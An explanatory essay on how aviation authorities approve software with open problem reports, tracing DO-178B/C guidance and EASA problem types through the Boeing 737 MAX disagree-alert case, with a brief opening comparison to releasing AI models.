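# Certifying aircraft software with known unresolved problems, and what the practice suggests for AI models

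## How aviation certifies software, and what an open problem report is

In aircraft software certification, a public authority decides whether an aircraft's software is safe enough for it to fly. The main authorities are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They can approve software with known faults. Companies write a problem report for each fault they find during development, and any report they have not closed by the day of approval is an *open problem report*. Developers of frontier AI models face a similar choice when deciding whether to release a model before resolving the problems an outside evaluator found.

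EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) and the FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) set the condition for accepting open problems in almost identical words. A company should resolve a problem in the most serious class before approval unless it can show that the effect on safety is acceptable, using a sufficient mitigation (a safeguard against the problem) or justification (a written argument about its effect). Both documents cover systems that could cause or contribute to a failure condition graded "Major" or worse on the five-grade scale set out below.

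### Who approves what

Authorities certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The company that asks for approval is called the *applicant*, and for a new aircraft it is normally the manufacturer. The authority consults the applicant and sets the regulations and special conditions that the design must meet, and the applicant then proposes how to meet them. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance on system safety in large aeroplanes, the applicant must then show compliance, and the FAA must find that the applicant has shown it.

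Most of the software comes from suppliers of flight computers, displays, radios and other equipment. A supplier can obtain its own authorisation for a piece of equipment, and is then the applicant for that equipment, but installing it in a particular aircraft still requires approval. The FAA distinguishes four levels: the item (a single hardware or software element), the equipment, the system and the product, which is the aircraft, engine or propeller. The company at each level manages its own problem reports. A company that cannot resolve a problem should describe it to the other affected companies in terms they can understand. The applicant is responsible for the whole process.

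Passing this information up the chain matters because a supplier often cannot tell how serious its own fault is. EASA gives the example of an engine that loses some or all of its thrust. That is a minor effect on the engine maker's scale, but it may be much worse for the aircraft.

The FAA also delegates part of its work to qualified people who make findings on its behalf, and who are often employees of the companies whose designs they review. Rushby, describing the arrangement as of 2011, acknowledged that it can look like a conflict of interest, but replied that insiders may know a system better than outside reviewers and that delegation lets the FAA put more people on the task.

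All this guidance is formally voluntary. Only the regulation is binding, and an applicant may propose another way of satisfying it, subject to the authority's approval. EASA adds that the alternative must give an equivalent level of safety.

### Failure conditions and their probabilities

The safety analysis starts before anyone looks at code. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and consider what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, given the phase of flight, the weather and the crew's ability to cope. They give each resulting *failure condition* one of five grades. The table shows shortened versions of the FAA's definitions and the average probability the FAA allows for each grade.

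| Failure condition | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Safety Effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew at most | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the pilots | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (for reference; applicants need not calculate it) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
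| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, pilots too burdened to be relied upon, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the pilots | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

A further rule is that no single failure may cause a Catastrophic condition, however low its estimated probability. The FAA also warns that conditions graded Minor or Major individually can be Hazardous or Catastrophic in combination.

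Rushby gives a derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft is assumed to have 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. If none of these conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A second derivation starts from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of those due to system failures. Dividing that rate of 10⁻⁷ among the same 100 conditions also gives 10⁻⁹. As Rushby notes, fleets are now much larger and fly more, so the assumptions are out of date and the figure is kept by convention. The FAA treats a calculation that meets the target as some evidence of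 compliance, but not necessarily enough.

### Why a software error has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate from service records how often a pump or a relay will break. Software does not wear out. A programmer's mistake is in every copy from the first flight, and it produces a wrong result whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. For this reason the FAA distinguishes *errors* (mistakes in requirements, design or implementation) from *failures*, in which something no longer works as intended. An error can cause a failure but does not count as one. *Introduction to DO-178C*, published by Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, states that there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will make a system fail.

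Testing can't supply the number either, at least for failures at the severe end of the scale, because a single test rig would need about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers can't rely on testing every possible state of the software instead, because in complex systems they may be unable even to determine all the states, as the FAA points out. The industry's software standard has a section on statistical models of software reliability, but the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) places it under "Alternative Methods".

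Engineers can judge how serious a software failure would be without knowing how likely a bug is. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can be deadly near the ground. Its software may be very complicated, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction, and engineers can grade each of these by its consequences.

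So confidence in the software depends on how carefully the company developed it, with more care for software that could do more harm. This is called *development assurance*. The standard for software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance, and a company that uses it should satisfy every objective for its software's *software level*. The level runs from A to E and depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, except those for the 1992 edition, DO-178B, which are mainly Rushby's.

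| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence | Objectives in DO-178B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 65 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 28 |
| E | No Safety Effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ansys, another software vendor, explains that "with independence" means the person who verifies a piece of work must not be the one who produced it. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, so the two levels differ more in who does the checking. The large increase in objectives is between Levels D and C. At Level D a company has to show, among other things, that the software's high-level requirements reflect what the aircraft system needs and that the finished code meets them. At Level C it also has to account for the detailed design between those requirements and the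 code.

For one Level A objective, for example, the company has to write tests from the requirements and then measure whether those tests exercise the decisions in the code thoroughly enough. Rushby observes that this also checks the requirements against the code. If the tests leave part of the program untouched, either the requirements are too vague or the program contains something that no requirement explains.

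The targets are failure rates, but the objectives are all about correctness, and companies just satisfy more of them at the higher levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. He takes up an answer from earlier work on software reliability. Extra assurance raises the probability that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs, and one can estimate a chance of failure from that probability. This connects the objectives to the targets, though the probability is a degree of belief rather than a measurement.

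Software can meet its high-level requirements and still be unsafe or fail to do its job if those requirements are wrong, and Rushby reports that most software errors start in the requirements. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and found that this argument depends on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements.

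Development assurance is supposed to give confidence that the developers have identified errors and corrected them. With an open problem, they have often identified the error but not corrected it. A rigorous process gives general confidence in the software but little assurance about a particular fault that the developers found and left in place, so the company has to argue separately that the fault is acceptable.

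### One problem through four states

That argument draws on problem reports. The FAA and EASA both define a problem report as a means to identify a problem and record how it was resolved. The problem can be anomalous software behaviour, but it can also be a departure from the company's own development plans and standards, or a deficiency in development data such as a requirement or a design document, even if the software has not misbehaved.

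In an invented example, a supplier is testing a computer that measures fuel, and a test engineer notices that the gauge shows the old quantity for several seconds after a brief loss of power. Once she enters this in the company's reporting system, with the software version and the steps that produce the fault, the problem is **recorded**.

It becomes **classified** when the company assigns it to one of a set of categories defined beforehand, with potential safety effects at the top and faulty documents near the bottom. EASA advises companies to classify problems as early as practical, even if only provisionally, because this draws attention to the ones that might matter. For a fault like this one, a review board would typically consider the consequences of leaving it in place at approval.

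Suppose a programmer then changes the code so that the gauge stays blank until it has a fresh reading, and new tests confirm that the change works. The problem is now **resolved**. A full mitigation would also resolve it. For example, the supplier might leave the faulty code alone and have another part of the system blank the gauge. Someone has to verify that either remedy works.

The last step is a formal review to confirm that the resolution works, which might end with the signature of the board that controls changes to the software. The problem is **closed** only after this review.

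A problem report counts as open if it has not been closed by the day of approval, so the label covers very different situations. The gauge may already be fixed and tested, with only a signature missing. Or the problem may only have been "classified", and the aircraft will enter service with the stale reading. The number of open reports is therefore a poor measure of how safe an aircraft is.

### Why companies leave problems open

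Companies do not fix every known problem before certification, mainly because changing the code undermines some of the evidence they have already collected. Requirements, code and tests refer to one another, so engineers have to work out what a change could affect, review it and rerun the relevant tests. At the higher software levels, someone other than the author has to repeat part of the checking. The new code is also the least tested code on the aircraft. A hurried correction to a harmless fault could introduce a harmful one, so a fault whose trigger and effect are well understood can be safer to fly with than the correction.

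That reasoning is weak when nobody has found the cause of the problem, because the company then cannot say with much confidence when the fault will appear or how bad it will be. It also gets weaker as the possible effect gets worse, and it is convenient for a manufacturer that is simply running late. But for the most serious problems, the condition set by the FAA and EASA concerns only whether the safety effect is acceptable, so a manufacturer cannot meet it by showing that a correction would be expensive or cause delay.

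EASA notes that some open problems concern only documentation. For example, a design description might cite the wrong paragraph of another document, even though the code is correct and the aircraft flies as it should. The company still has to record the error and show that it cannot affect safety or function, but it can reasonably wait to correct it until it next reissues the document.

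## 1992 to 2017: the first rules for approving software with known problems

Authorities could approve software with unresolved problems long before EASA and the FAA published their guidance in 2020 and 2022. For much of that time, the main written rule was one item in DO-178B's list of things a company had to tell the authority. DO-178B is the 1992 edition of the software standard.

### The clauses in the standard

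Section 7.2.3 of DO-178B covers problem reporting and corrective action, and section 11.17 covers the content of a problem report. A company following them records each problem and what it did about it. Section 11.20 describes the Software Accomplishment Summary, the document in which the company tells the authority how its software met the standard. The company had to include in it "a summary of problem reports unresolved at the time of certification" and "a statement of functional limitations", as quoted in EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a draft memorandum on applying DO-178B.

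For the fuel computer in the earlier example, the company could have satisfied the item in two sentences by writing that the gauge shows the old quantity for several seconds after a brief loss of power, and that the reading is unreliable during that time. The item does not require the company to explain why the fault is acceptable. It does not sort problems into classes, so the same list could include a misprint in a design document and a misleading fuel reading. It also gives no test for deciding which problems the company must fix first, and does not require the company to tell the other companies whose equipment the fault might affect.

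That last gap mattered because, as EASA observed in 2011, applicants and their suppliers could track problems inconsistently and with different tools. This made it hard for the applicant or the authority to tell how many problems were open and how serious they were.

The committee that wrote DO-178C started meeting in 2005 and finished in November 2011. According to Holloway and Graydon, its instructions were to stay compatible with the 1992 edition unless that edition did not adequately address current practice, new trends or changing technology. The committee therefore updated the standard rather than rewriting it. Problem reporting remained part of *configuration management*, the work of tracking which versions of the requirements, code and tests belong together.

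### Where known problems enter the argument

DO-178C rarely gives reasons for its objectives. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind them in *Explicate '78*. They kept to the wording of the standard, added as little reasoning of their own as they could, and asked FAA specialists to comment on successive versions.

They separated the main argument, which is about the software, from a *confidence argument* about whether the evidence for its premises is good enough. At Level D, the main argument's premises are that the high-level requirements properly express what the aircraft system needs from the software, and that the finished code satisfies those requirements. If both are true, the software performs its function at an acceptable level of safety. The confidence argument depends on adequate planning, checking of the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance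 and liaison with the authority.

Holloway and Graydon place problem reporting in the confidence argument, where it shares one of the six premises supporting the claim that configuration management is adequate with the control and review of changes. They explain that without problem reporting, people might find problems and then lose track of them. The configuration management objectives apply at every level from D to A, though the standard requires tighter control of some documents at the higher levels.

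A company can therefore satisfy this premise by showing that it has a working system for recording and tracking faults. The Level D argument, which Holloway and Graydon set out in full, has no premise that the remaining faults are acceptable. Some of those faults would contradict the main argument. For example, if a high-level requirement calls for a gauge to go blank after a loss of power, and the code leaves the old reading on display, then the premise that the code satisfies its requirements is false. Every claim in the argument is implicitly qualified as holding to an appropriate degree of confidence, but that qualification covers uncertainty about whether the claim is true, and here the company knows of a specific exception.

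The company could restore the premise by rewriting the requirement to permit the old reading. But it would then have to show that the new requirement still reflects what the aircraft needs, which is the same question the fault raised.

This gap comes partly from Holloway and Graydon's method. They left out almost all the activities that the standard describes, because a company may propose different ones, and they cited whole documents as evidence rather than particular passages. An instruction about what to write in the Software Accomplishment Summary would therefore not appear as a premise. Still, the argument relies on a separate safety process, so it does show that someone in that process who knows the aircraft has to decide whether a known fault, such as a few seconds of old fuel data, matters.

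### Sorting problems into types

Authorities and industry tried to supply the missing classes in supplementary papers. The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of software specialists from the authorities, addressed open problem reports in its paper CAST-7. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a software vendor's introduction to the standard, describes the CAST papers as detailed discussions of various subjects.

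DO-248C is a companion volume to DO-178C, and both were published in December 2011. It clarifies the standard through 84 frequently asked questions and 21 discussion papers. Discussion Paper 9 sorts open problems into Types 0, 1A, 1B, 2, 3A, 3B and 4. EASA had used the same numbers, except for Type 4, in its draft memorandum of February 2011.

The DO-178B glossary defines a *fault*, as distinct from an error or a failure, as the form an error takes in the software. A fault can stay there for years without causing a failure if the conditions that would trigger it never arise.

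The table gives shortened versions of the definitions in the draft by EASA, with invented examples for the fuel computer.

| Type | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Under certain conditions the system fails, with an effect on safety | After a brief loss of power the gauge shows the old quantity for the rest of the flight, so the crew may believe they have more fuel than they do |
| 1A | The system fails with no effect on safety, but with a "significant" effect on its function | The gauge goes blank for several seconds, and the aircraft manufacturer has confirmed that this does not affect safety |
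| 1B | The system fails with no effect on safety and no "significant" effect on its function | The computer puts a slightly wrong time on a maintenance message |
| 2 | The software contains a fault that does not lead to a failure and that the crew could not detect in any foreseeable conditions | A calculation would go wrong at a temperature that the fuel cannot reach |
| 3A | The company departed from its plans or standards in a way that could lower confidence in the software | The test team left out some of the planned tests |
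| 3B | The company departed from its plans, but confidence in the software is unaffected | A reviewer used an old form with the same questions as the new one |

Type 4 in Paper 9 fell outside this range of safety effects, functional effects and departures from plan. None of the four broader classes that EASA introduced in 2020 covered Type 4, so a company that wanted to keep it had to add its own class.

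In practice, an engineer could often make a case for more than one type. Suppose the fuel computer is required to blank the gauge after any loss of power. The test plan called for long and short interruptions, but the team tested only the long ones. An engineer who classifies the problem by its cause would choose Type 3A, because the team departed from its plan and confidence in the software is lower. Another engineer, who considers its possible effect in flight, would choose Type 0, because nobody knows whether the gauge goes blank after a short interruption, and if it doesn't, the crew could act on a false reading.

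Under the draft, a problem could be Type 3 only if it was not Type 0, 1 or 2. But an engineer can't apply that rule without knowing the problem's effect, and finding that out required the missing tests. In its 2020 guidance, EASA described a similar case, in which a company had not completely verified a requirement because of a deficiency in its process, and advised against treating the case as only a process problem.

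The choice of type could determine whether the same missing tests delayed approval or became one entry in a summary. Under the draft, a company had to correct a Type 0 problem or find an adequate mitigation before certification. A limited number of Type 3 problems would not normally prevent certification, as long as the company recorded them, briefly explained why each one remained open and planned to close them.

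Faults with a small effect on safety were also hard to classify. Read literally, the draft puts a fault that leads to a Minor failure condition in Type 0, because Type 1 was for failures with no effect on safety. But EASA, looking back in 2020, described Types 1A and 1B as covering failures with a minor effect on safety or none, which would put the same fault in Type 1A. It added that some applicants might have used Type 1A even for problems linked to Major failure conditions.

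How a problem was classified also depended on the meaning of "significant". For Types 1A and 1B, the aircraft manufacturer and the supplier had to agree on a meaning for each system, and EASA suggested an effect in the cockpit as one possible criterion. Defining the word separately for each system was reasonable, since a blank screen matters more on some equipment than on others, but it meant that two pairs of companies could put similar faults in different types. For departures from plan, the draft gave only a general test, which was whether they might reduce confidence in the software. EASA later dropped the idea of a "significant deviation" because it was ambiguous.

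### The European memorandum of 2011

The types were part of a longer set of instructions. Companies could use another set of types if each one corresponded to a single type in the memorandum. EASA issued the memorandum in August 2011, after consulting on the draft, and made editorial corrections in December. The details below are from the February draft, which covered equipment at every software level except E.

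EASA began with the general objective that companies should minimise the number and severity of open problems in any software they submit for certification, and should not treat the rest of the guidance as a reason to do otherwise.

It also allowed only the manufacturer of the aircraft or engine to assess or confirm how a fault in a supplier's equipment affected the aircraft or engine. A supplier that classified a fault as Type 1 was claiming that the resulting failure had no effect on safety, and the manufacturer had to confirm that claim.

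This could work only if the manufacturer heard about the fault, so EASA wanted the applicant's plans to explain how suppliers, and their own suppliers, would report any problem that could affect safety, performance, operation, confidence in the software or compliance with the rules. Each supplier was to have only one problem reporting system, so that it could not keep some problems in a second system that the applicant didn't see. If a supplier's system was incompatible with the applicant's, the applicant had to plan a check that translating reports between the two didn't change their content. The plans also had to describe how specialists in areas such as flight testing and human factors would help review the problems, since a programmer may not know how a pilot would react to a gauge that goes blank during an approach.

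Companies also had to look for the root cause of every open problem as far as possible, and justify any case where they could not find it. For a fault in the code, they had to identify both the error and any related departure from the development method. If the gauge shows old data because a reviewer skipped a check, the same omission may have let through other errors, which an assessment of the gauge alone would miss.

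In place of the brief summary in DO-178B, the draft had a list of what the Software Accomplishment Summary should record about each problem:

- its identification number and type
- whether it affects the function of the system, and how
- a short description, with the root cause if known
- the date the company opened the report and the date it planned to close it
- a brief justification for leaving it open
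- any mitigation needed to prevent an effect on safety
- any connection with other open problems

The last item was there because problems can make one another worse. Suppose that after a loss of power, one fault leaves an old reading on the fuel gauge and another delays the low-fuel warning. The company might accept the first because the warning still works, and the second because the crew can read the gauge. If the aircraft has both faults, neither justification is true. EASA wanted its own reviewers to make sure that the applicant had looked for such combinations.

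A justification can also stop being true when a company moves software to another aircraft. For example, a false reading that is tolerable when pilots have a second, independent gauge may be dangerous in an aircraft without one. Companies that reused software therefore had to reassess its existing problems for the new aircraft or engine.

For Type 0 problems, the draft's condition was stricter than the one EASA adopted in 2020, which is that the effect on safety must be acceptable. In 2011 EASA wanted the company to correct the problem or mitigate it so that there were *no* adverse effects on the safety of the aircraft or engine. EASA gave operating limitations as an example of a mitigation, but the condition, taken literally, would have ruled out many ordinary ones. For example, an instruction to ignore the fuel gauge for one minute after a loss of power would reduce the danger, but pilots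 can forget an instruction, so some effect on safety would probably remain.

The draft also treated a large number of Type 2 or Type 3 problems, or the lack of a plan to close them, as a sign of poor assurance, and EASA could reject an application on that ground. The reasoning was that if a company has departed from its own plans hundreds of times, the authority has less reason to trust the evidence those plans were supposed to produce. EASA did not set an upper limit, but left the applicant to describe how it would arrive at one. A company can get around a limit on the number of reports by combining several faults in one report.

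After certification, the company still had to correct each problem within a time that suited its consequences, and remove any operating limitation as soon as it could. Its plans had to include a way of setting deadlines for the problems, including its suppliers', that it wanted to leave unresolved at certification.

EASA expected the person responsible for certification to review such problems, with help from flight test and other specialists if necessary. That person could refuse to let a problem stay open if there were concerns about safety. Before EASA's own test pilots took part in test flights, the reviewer also had to decide whether any problems that could affect safety or operation called for limitations or special procedures.

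### Several sets of guidance at once

All this applied to software developed under DO-178B. In October 2013 the agency proposed a second version of the memorandum for projects using DO-178C, while projects under DO-178B were to continue with the first. The list of changes in EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013) describes Discussion Paper 9 as having clarified the earlier section on problem reports.

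The United States also had supplementary guidance. The FAA added four chapters to its *Software Approval Guidelines*, an order for its staff, to help them approve software and check that applicants' processes met the objectives of DO-178B. Under the European proposal of 2013, a company seeking approval from both authorities at the same time had to follow the current American guidance as well as the memorandum.

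Aircraft systems and electronic hardware had their own guidance on problem reports, and in 2020 EASA called the guidance across software, systems and hardware inconsistent and incomplete. A manufacturer assembling an aircraft from many suppliers' equipment could receive one list of open problems sorted by the 2011 memorandum, another by Paper 9 and a third by a supplier's own scheme, and would have to work out which entries described the same kind of risk.

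## 2017 to 2020: a known display fault on the Boeing 737 MAX

In August 2017, while companies were still using these different sets of guidance, Boeing found that a cockpit warning did not work on most of its new 737 MAX aircraft. The FAA had approved the first model five months earlier. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after one of the aircraft had crashed.

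The fault was not an open problem report as EASA and the FAA later defined the term, because Boeing found it after approval. It would have become one if Boeing had sought a later approval of the same software without correcting the fault. Like a company with an open problem report, though, Boeing had to decide whether it could justify leaving a known fault in place.

Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and they were highly critical of Boeing. Their history of the software relies heavily on a letter from the supplier's lawyer, and their description of the decision to wait relies on what Boeing told them. Both companies had an interest in how these events were described, although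 the committee also had copies of the problem reports and some internal emails.

### What the alert was for

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and they lose lift, which is called a stall. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two sensors, one on each side of the flight deck.

These sensors sometimes fail, so the display software compares their readings. If they differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the software should show the pilots the message "AOA DISAGREE". Boeing made this alert standard on the previous generation of the 737 in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and intended it to be standard on the MAX too.

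Boeing also sold an optional angle-of-attack indicator, a dial that shows the angle itself. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

### How a correction disabled the alert

Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, wrote the display software to Boeing's specification. After a joint review in January 2014, Boeing required the alert to depend on the optional dial. In June, Collins noticed that the high-level requirement for the alert did not mention the dial, and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that the alert should work without the dial. The versions that Collins delivered in January and April 2015 followed that instruction.

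Boeing then found a different fault. The disagree alert could appear while a flag on the display showed that one side had no valid angle-of-attack reading. The alert was meaningless in that case, because the software was comparing a reading with invalid data. Boeing opened a problem report in May 2015. In July, Collins changed the software to check whether the dial was on the display before showing the alert. This stopped the meaningless alerts, but it also prevented genuine ones on aircraft without the dial.

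Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the fault with the flag had gone, and closed the problem report on 29 July 2015. It would have needed a further test, with two conflicting readings and no dial, to see what else the correction had changed. The House committee found no sign that anyone at Boeing realised the correction had reversed the decision of November 2014, and the new fault went through certification unnoticed. Companies that prefer to leave a harmless fault alone cite the risk that correcting it will introduce a new one.

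In a statement on 5 May 2019, which Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* reproduces, Boeing said that the software delivered to it had linked the alert to the dial. That is accurate, but it leaves out that Boeing had asked for the link in January 2014 and had tested and accepted the change that restored it.

### The decision to wait until 2020

Boeing found the link during routine tests and opened a new problem report with Collins on 10 August 2017. It then reviewed whether the fault made the aircraft unsafe and whether the correction could wait. Boeing later said that systems engineers, pilots and specialists in crew operations had taken part in the review, but that its senior leaders did not know of the fault until after the first crash.

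The reviewers concluded that the missing alert did not reduce safety, so they postponed the correction until the next planned update of the display software, due in 2020 with a larger model, the MAX 10. An *authorised representative*, someone at Boeing who made findings on the FAA's behalf, agreed that it could wait. That September, Boeing recorded the decision in a certification document for the display system, and in November it confirmed the decision to Collins.

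Boeing's main reason was that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely. It gave them supplementary information and might direct their attention to the airspeed and altitude alerts, but no crew action depended on it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety authority's report on the first crash, gives as a further reason that other alerts for maintenance staff, such as those for a stuck or bent sensor, were still available. Under EASA's 2011 problem types, Boeing's conclusion would probably have made this a Type 1A problem, which has a significant effect on function but none on safety.

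These reasons support the claim that a crew can fly safely without the alert, but they are less convincing if the crew believes the alert works. As KNKT points out, pilots trained on earlier 737s would know about the alert but would not know that it could not appear on an aircraft without the dial. If one sensor failed, they could take the alert's absence to mean that the two sensors agreed.

Boeing could have corrected that belief by telling the airlines. Its problem report included a note about informing them through a *Fleet Team Digest*, a publication about problems with aircraft in service. In October 2017 a Boeing employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred the digest because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and crews had no procedure to follow. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it.

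In August 2018, a year after finding the fault, Boeing produced a manual for the Indonesian airline Lion Air that still described and pictured a working alert. In October 2019 John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told the House committee that he was not sure why the company had not notified its customers. Boeing's judgement that the alert was not needed for safety was a reason to delay a software change, which takes time and testing, but a much weaker reason to withhold a notice, which would have taken little work and could not have introduced a new fault.

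Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018. More than 80 percent of them did not have the dial, so the committee estimated that about 200 were flying without a working alert.

### When the FAA and the airlines found out

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told the FAA about the problem with the alert only after the crash. An FAA official in Reuters' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* said Boeing disclosed it in November 2018, after a 13-month delay. The delay was about 15 months if counted from the problem report of August 2017.

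However, the authorised representative, who acted for the FAA from inside Boeing, had known about the fault since 2017 and had agreed to the delay. According to the official, the FAA's own staff had not heard of the fault. The representative's agreement was also the only check on Boeing's reasoning made on the FAA's behalf. Congress responded to the MAX crashes with a law on aircraft certification, which took effect in December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

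On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack data. It listed the disagree alert as one possible sign of this, but only "if the AOA indicator option is installed". A careful reader could infer that other aircraft had no alert. Boeing explained the fault publicly six months later, in the statement of 5 May. The statement came six days after the trade publication AIN reported the fault, according to its article *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

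### MCAS was a separate problem

The alert is easy to confuse with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which had a far larger part in the crash. MCAS is a flight-control function that earlier 737s did not have. When the angle of attack is high and a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up, it pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

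MCAS took its reading from only one of the two sensors. On flight 610 the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false reading. The captain countered this for a time by adjusting the stabiliser, but the first officer took over the controls near the end and did not adjust it enough. The aircraft went into a dive, and the crew could not recover.

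KNKT traces this partly to how Boeing classified the failure condition. Boeing treated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as Major because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. That classification did not require a second sensor. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the accident. With two sensors on each aircraft, one failure in that time gives a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a Major condition but above the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a Hazardous one. A rate calculated from one failure is very uncertain, but KNKT argues that a more severe classification should have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

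Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in each activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more movement at low speed. Two activations at the new limit were enough to move the stabiliser to its maximum nose-down position if the pilots did not correct them. Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after this change but did not update all the safety documents, so some FAA specialists may not have known about the change.

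The alert failed because the software did not meet Boeing's requirements, but the danger in MCAS came from a design that Boeing had approved. Correcting the alert would have given the pilots another message but would not have stopped MCAS from acting on a false reading.

### What part the missing alert played

The missing alert probably mattered most on the ground, the night before the crash. On 28 October, maintenance staff in Denpasar had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read 21 degrees wrong, and nobody detected the error during installation. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout, messages appeared about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew eventually cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

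The captain reported some of the problems in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stall warning or that the crew had switched off the motor. The maintenance procedures for the airspeed and altitude messages called for leak tests on the air pressure system and a visual inspection of the sensors. They did not require a check of the angle the sensors were reading, which the procedure for an "AOA DISAGREE" message did require.

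KNKT therefore found that the missing alert contributed to the engineer's failure to correct the problem. It reasoned that if the message had appeared, the crew would most likely have recorded it and the right procedure would have detected the faulty sensor. This is plausible but not certain, because the same captain had left a continuous stall warning out of the log.

The case is weaker for the accident flight. KNKT concluded that the lack of the alert made it harder for the crew to diagnose the failure. But it also found that the many warnings on that flight hid the real problem and added to the crew's workload. Another message might have pointed the crew to the sensor or just added to their workload.

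KNKT listed the failure to enable the alert as one of nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The House committee described the alert as one of at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor, along with the repair company's tests and the installation test in Denpasar. But it accepted that Boeing's handling of the alert "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft".

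A second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. It too had false angle-of-attack data, and its alert did not work because the airline had not bought the dial. Boeing had already sent out the November bulletin by then.

The fault in the alert shows how a justification can be sound for one aircraft and weaker for the next. Boeing said in a 2019 statement that the alert had never been considered a safety feature on commercial jets. But a false angle-of-attack reading could set off MCAS on the MAX and not on earlier 737s, so diagnosing a faulty sensor quickly mattered more on the MAX. In a 2011 draft, EASA asked companies to look for connections between open problems, but that might not have helped here. Boeing regarded the use of one sensor for MCAS as an acceptable design, so it might never have appeared on a list of problems to compare with the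 missing alert.

### The rules that apply after approval

After an aircraft enters service, the American regulation 14 CFR 21.3 still requires a company that holds an approval to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA. Whether a defect must be reported depends partly on what it could lead to, and the company judges that first. If it wrongly decides that a fault is harmless, the FAA may never get the report it would need to disagree.

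A manufacturer must also build each new aircraft to the design that the FAA approved. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress in a July 2019 letter that the regulations did not require a disagree alert. But Boeing had included one in the approved design, so the alert had to work on every MAX it produced. In October 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, conceded that the company had made a mistake.

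This rule makes the date of discovery important. If Boeing had found the fault before March 2017, it could have reported the fault as unresolved and asked the FAA to approve the software anyway. After approval, the same fault meant that each new aircraft without the dial departed from the approved design, even if Boeing was right about safety. As of September 2020, the House committee knew of no penalty the FAA had imposed for this.

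The FAA can also issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It issued one on 7 November 2018 to warn MAX crews about false angle-of-attack data, but it did not treat the missing alert as an unsafe condition. According to Boeing's account to the committee, a Boeing safety board decided in December that the missing alert was not a safety issue, and an FAA board agreed in February 2019. Both boards knew about the first crash, so their decisions give some support to Boeing's 2017 judgement. But both decided before KNKT published its findings about maintenance.

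Boeing dropped its plan to wait until 2020. It sent Collins new requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the corrected software on 25 February 2019. Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with it when the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019), Boeing promised a working alert on all new MAX aircraft and a service bulletin giving airlines technical instructions for activating it on those already delivered.

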